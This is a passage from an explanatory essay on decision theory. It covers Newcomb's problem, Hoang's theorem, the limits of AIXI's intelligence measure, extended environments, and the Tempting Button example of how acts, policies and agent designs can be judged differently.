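$$\frac{r}{R}\le\frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The right-hand side measures how much better the belief system expects Omega to predict the agent than it can itself. It is zero if Omega has no additional information, and 1 if Omega will be certain of the agent's choice. With the usual prizes and $p$ at 50 per cent, the results are:

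| Omega's forecast, each value equally likely | Expected reward for one box | Expected reward for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 49% or 51% | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 40% or 60% | $520,000 | $481,000 |
| 1% or 99% | $980,200 | $20,800 |

One-boxing has the higher expected reward even if Omega is far from infallible, as long as the two possible forecasts are each more than about 1.6 percentage points from 50 per cent. But an agent should take both boxes if it thinks it knows itself as well as Omega knows it.

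Hoang calculates expected rewards as EDT does, so his theorem shows when an evidential agent should take one box. It gives a causal theorist no reason to change their view, because CDT recommends taking both boxes in every row.

### What AIXI's optimality covers

Hoang points out that his ten-box result doesn't apply to AIXI. AIXI's environments respond only to its actions, so none of them can make the reward depend on how likely AIXI is to choose a box. AIXI can always take the action it believes is best, but only because Hutter's definition leaves out worlds where this is impossible. Hoang considers that restriction unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world and can be analysed by others.

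The same restriction limits what AIXI's intelligence score means. Legg and Hutter's measure gives a policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the policy earns in it. The sum includes full, empty and linked environments, but none in which Omega reads the policy and then fills the box. AIXI's top score therefore tells us nothing about how well AIXI does against such an Omega.

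*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that does cover these cases. The measure keeps Legg and Hutter's formula but sums over "extended environments", which can simulate the agent to find out what it would do in any situation. The definition includes the fairness condition, because an environment must respond in the same way to any two programs with the same policy and so can't punish an agent merely for running a certain algorithm.

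The new measure can distinguish agents that score the same on the old one. Suppose that two agents always choose "a", but would behave differently if they found that they had chosen "b". Neither ever chooses "b", so they get the same reward in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can reward one agent and not the other, based on what each would do after choosing "b".

Alexander and colleagues define their measure only for computable agents, so AIXI has no score. They say the definition could cover uncomputable agents if the universal machine had access to an oracle, but they don't pursue this. They also say their framework makes it clear that the best strategy in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. A causal theorist can accept that this is the best policy. The measure scores an agent's whole policy, so we can't use it to judge whether taking one box is the better act once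 Omega has filled the boxes.

### One button, three verdicts

In Tempting Button, one of Alexander and colleagues' environments, judgements of acts and policies can differ. On each turn there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent's room has a button. If it does, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. If it doesn't, the agent's action has no effect, and the environment simulates what the agent would have done with a button. It then gives −1 if the agent would have pushed it and 1 if it wouldn't have.

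An agent that sees a button gains 2 by pushing it, and pushing doesn't reduce its later rewards. But an agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran each of four standard reinforcement learners five times, for 100,000 steps per run. The average rewards ranged from −0.50 to −0.24 per turn, so none came close to the best policy.

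Alexander and colleagues think that an agent could discover the pattern only by considering its own hypothetical behaviour. But a learner that tested whole policies might find it by accident. If it went long enough without pushing a button, the rooms without buttons would start to give a reward of 1 instead of −1.

Now suppose that a designer has to give an agent one fixed rule before knowing where it will work. Some buildings are like Tempting Button. The rest are ordinary, with the same rewards for buttons and none for rooms without them. In an ordinary building, always pushing earns 0.25 per turn and never pushing earns −0.25. If 20 per cent of the buildings are tempting, the three judgements are:

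| What we judge | Push | Don't push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, with a button in front of the agent | 1 | −1 | Push |
| The policy, in a tempting building | −0.5 | 0.5 | Don't push |
| The design, before the building is known | 0.1 | −0.1 | Push |

The designer should choose the pushing rule as long as fewer than a third of the buildings are tempting. An agent that follows this rule may do badly in a tempting building, but that doesn't show that the designer made a mistake. If the designer could build an agent that recognised which building it was in, that agent would earn more than one following either fixed rule.

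In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the better act if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, but one-boxing is the better policy. If Omega will read the agent's code, a designer who wants the agent to end up rich should build a one-boxer. Greene treats the question of which agent to build separately when Omega makes its prediction before the agent exists. Nothing about the agent can then influence Omega, so an experiment could test only the process that produced the agent, which he calls the "agent generator".

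A designer can also choose an agent too late to affect what is in the box. If Omega filled the box last week after studying the designer, a two-boxing agent will now collect $1,000 more than a one-boxing agent, whatever the box holds. The designer, rather than the agent, then faces Newcomb's problem when deciding which one to build.
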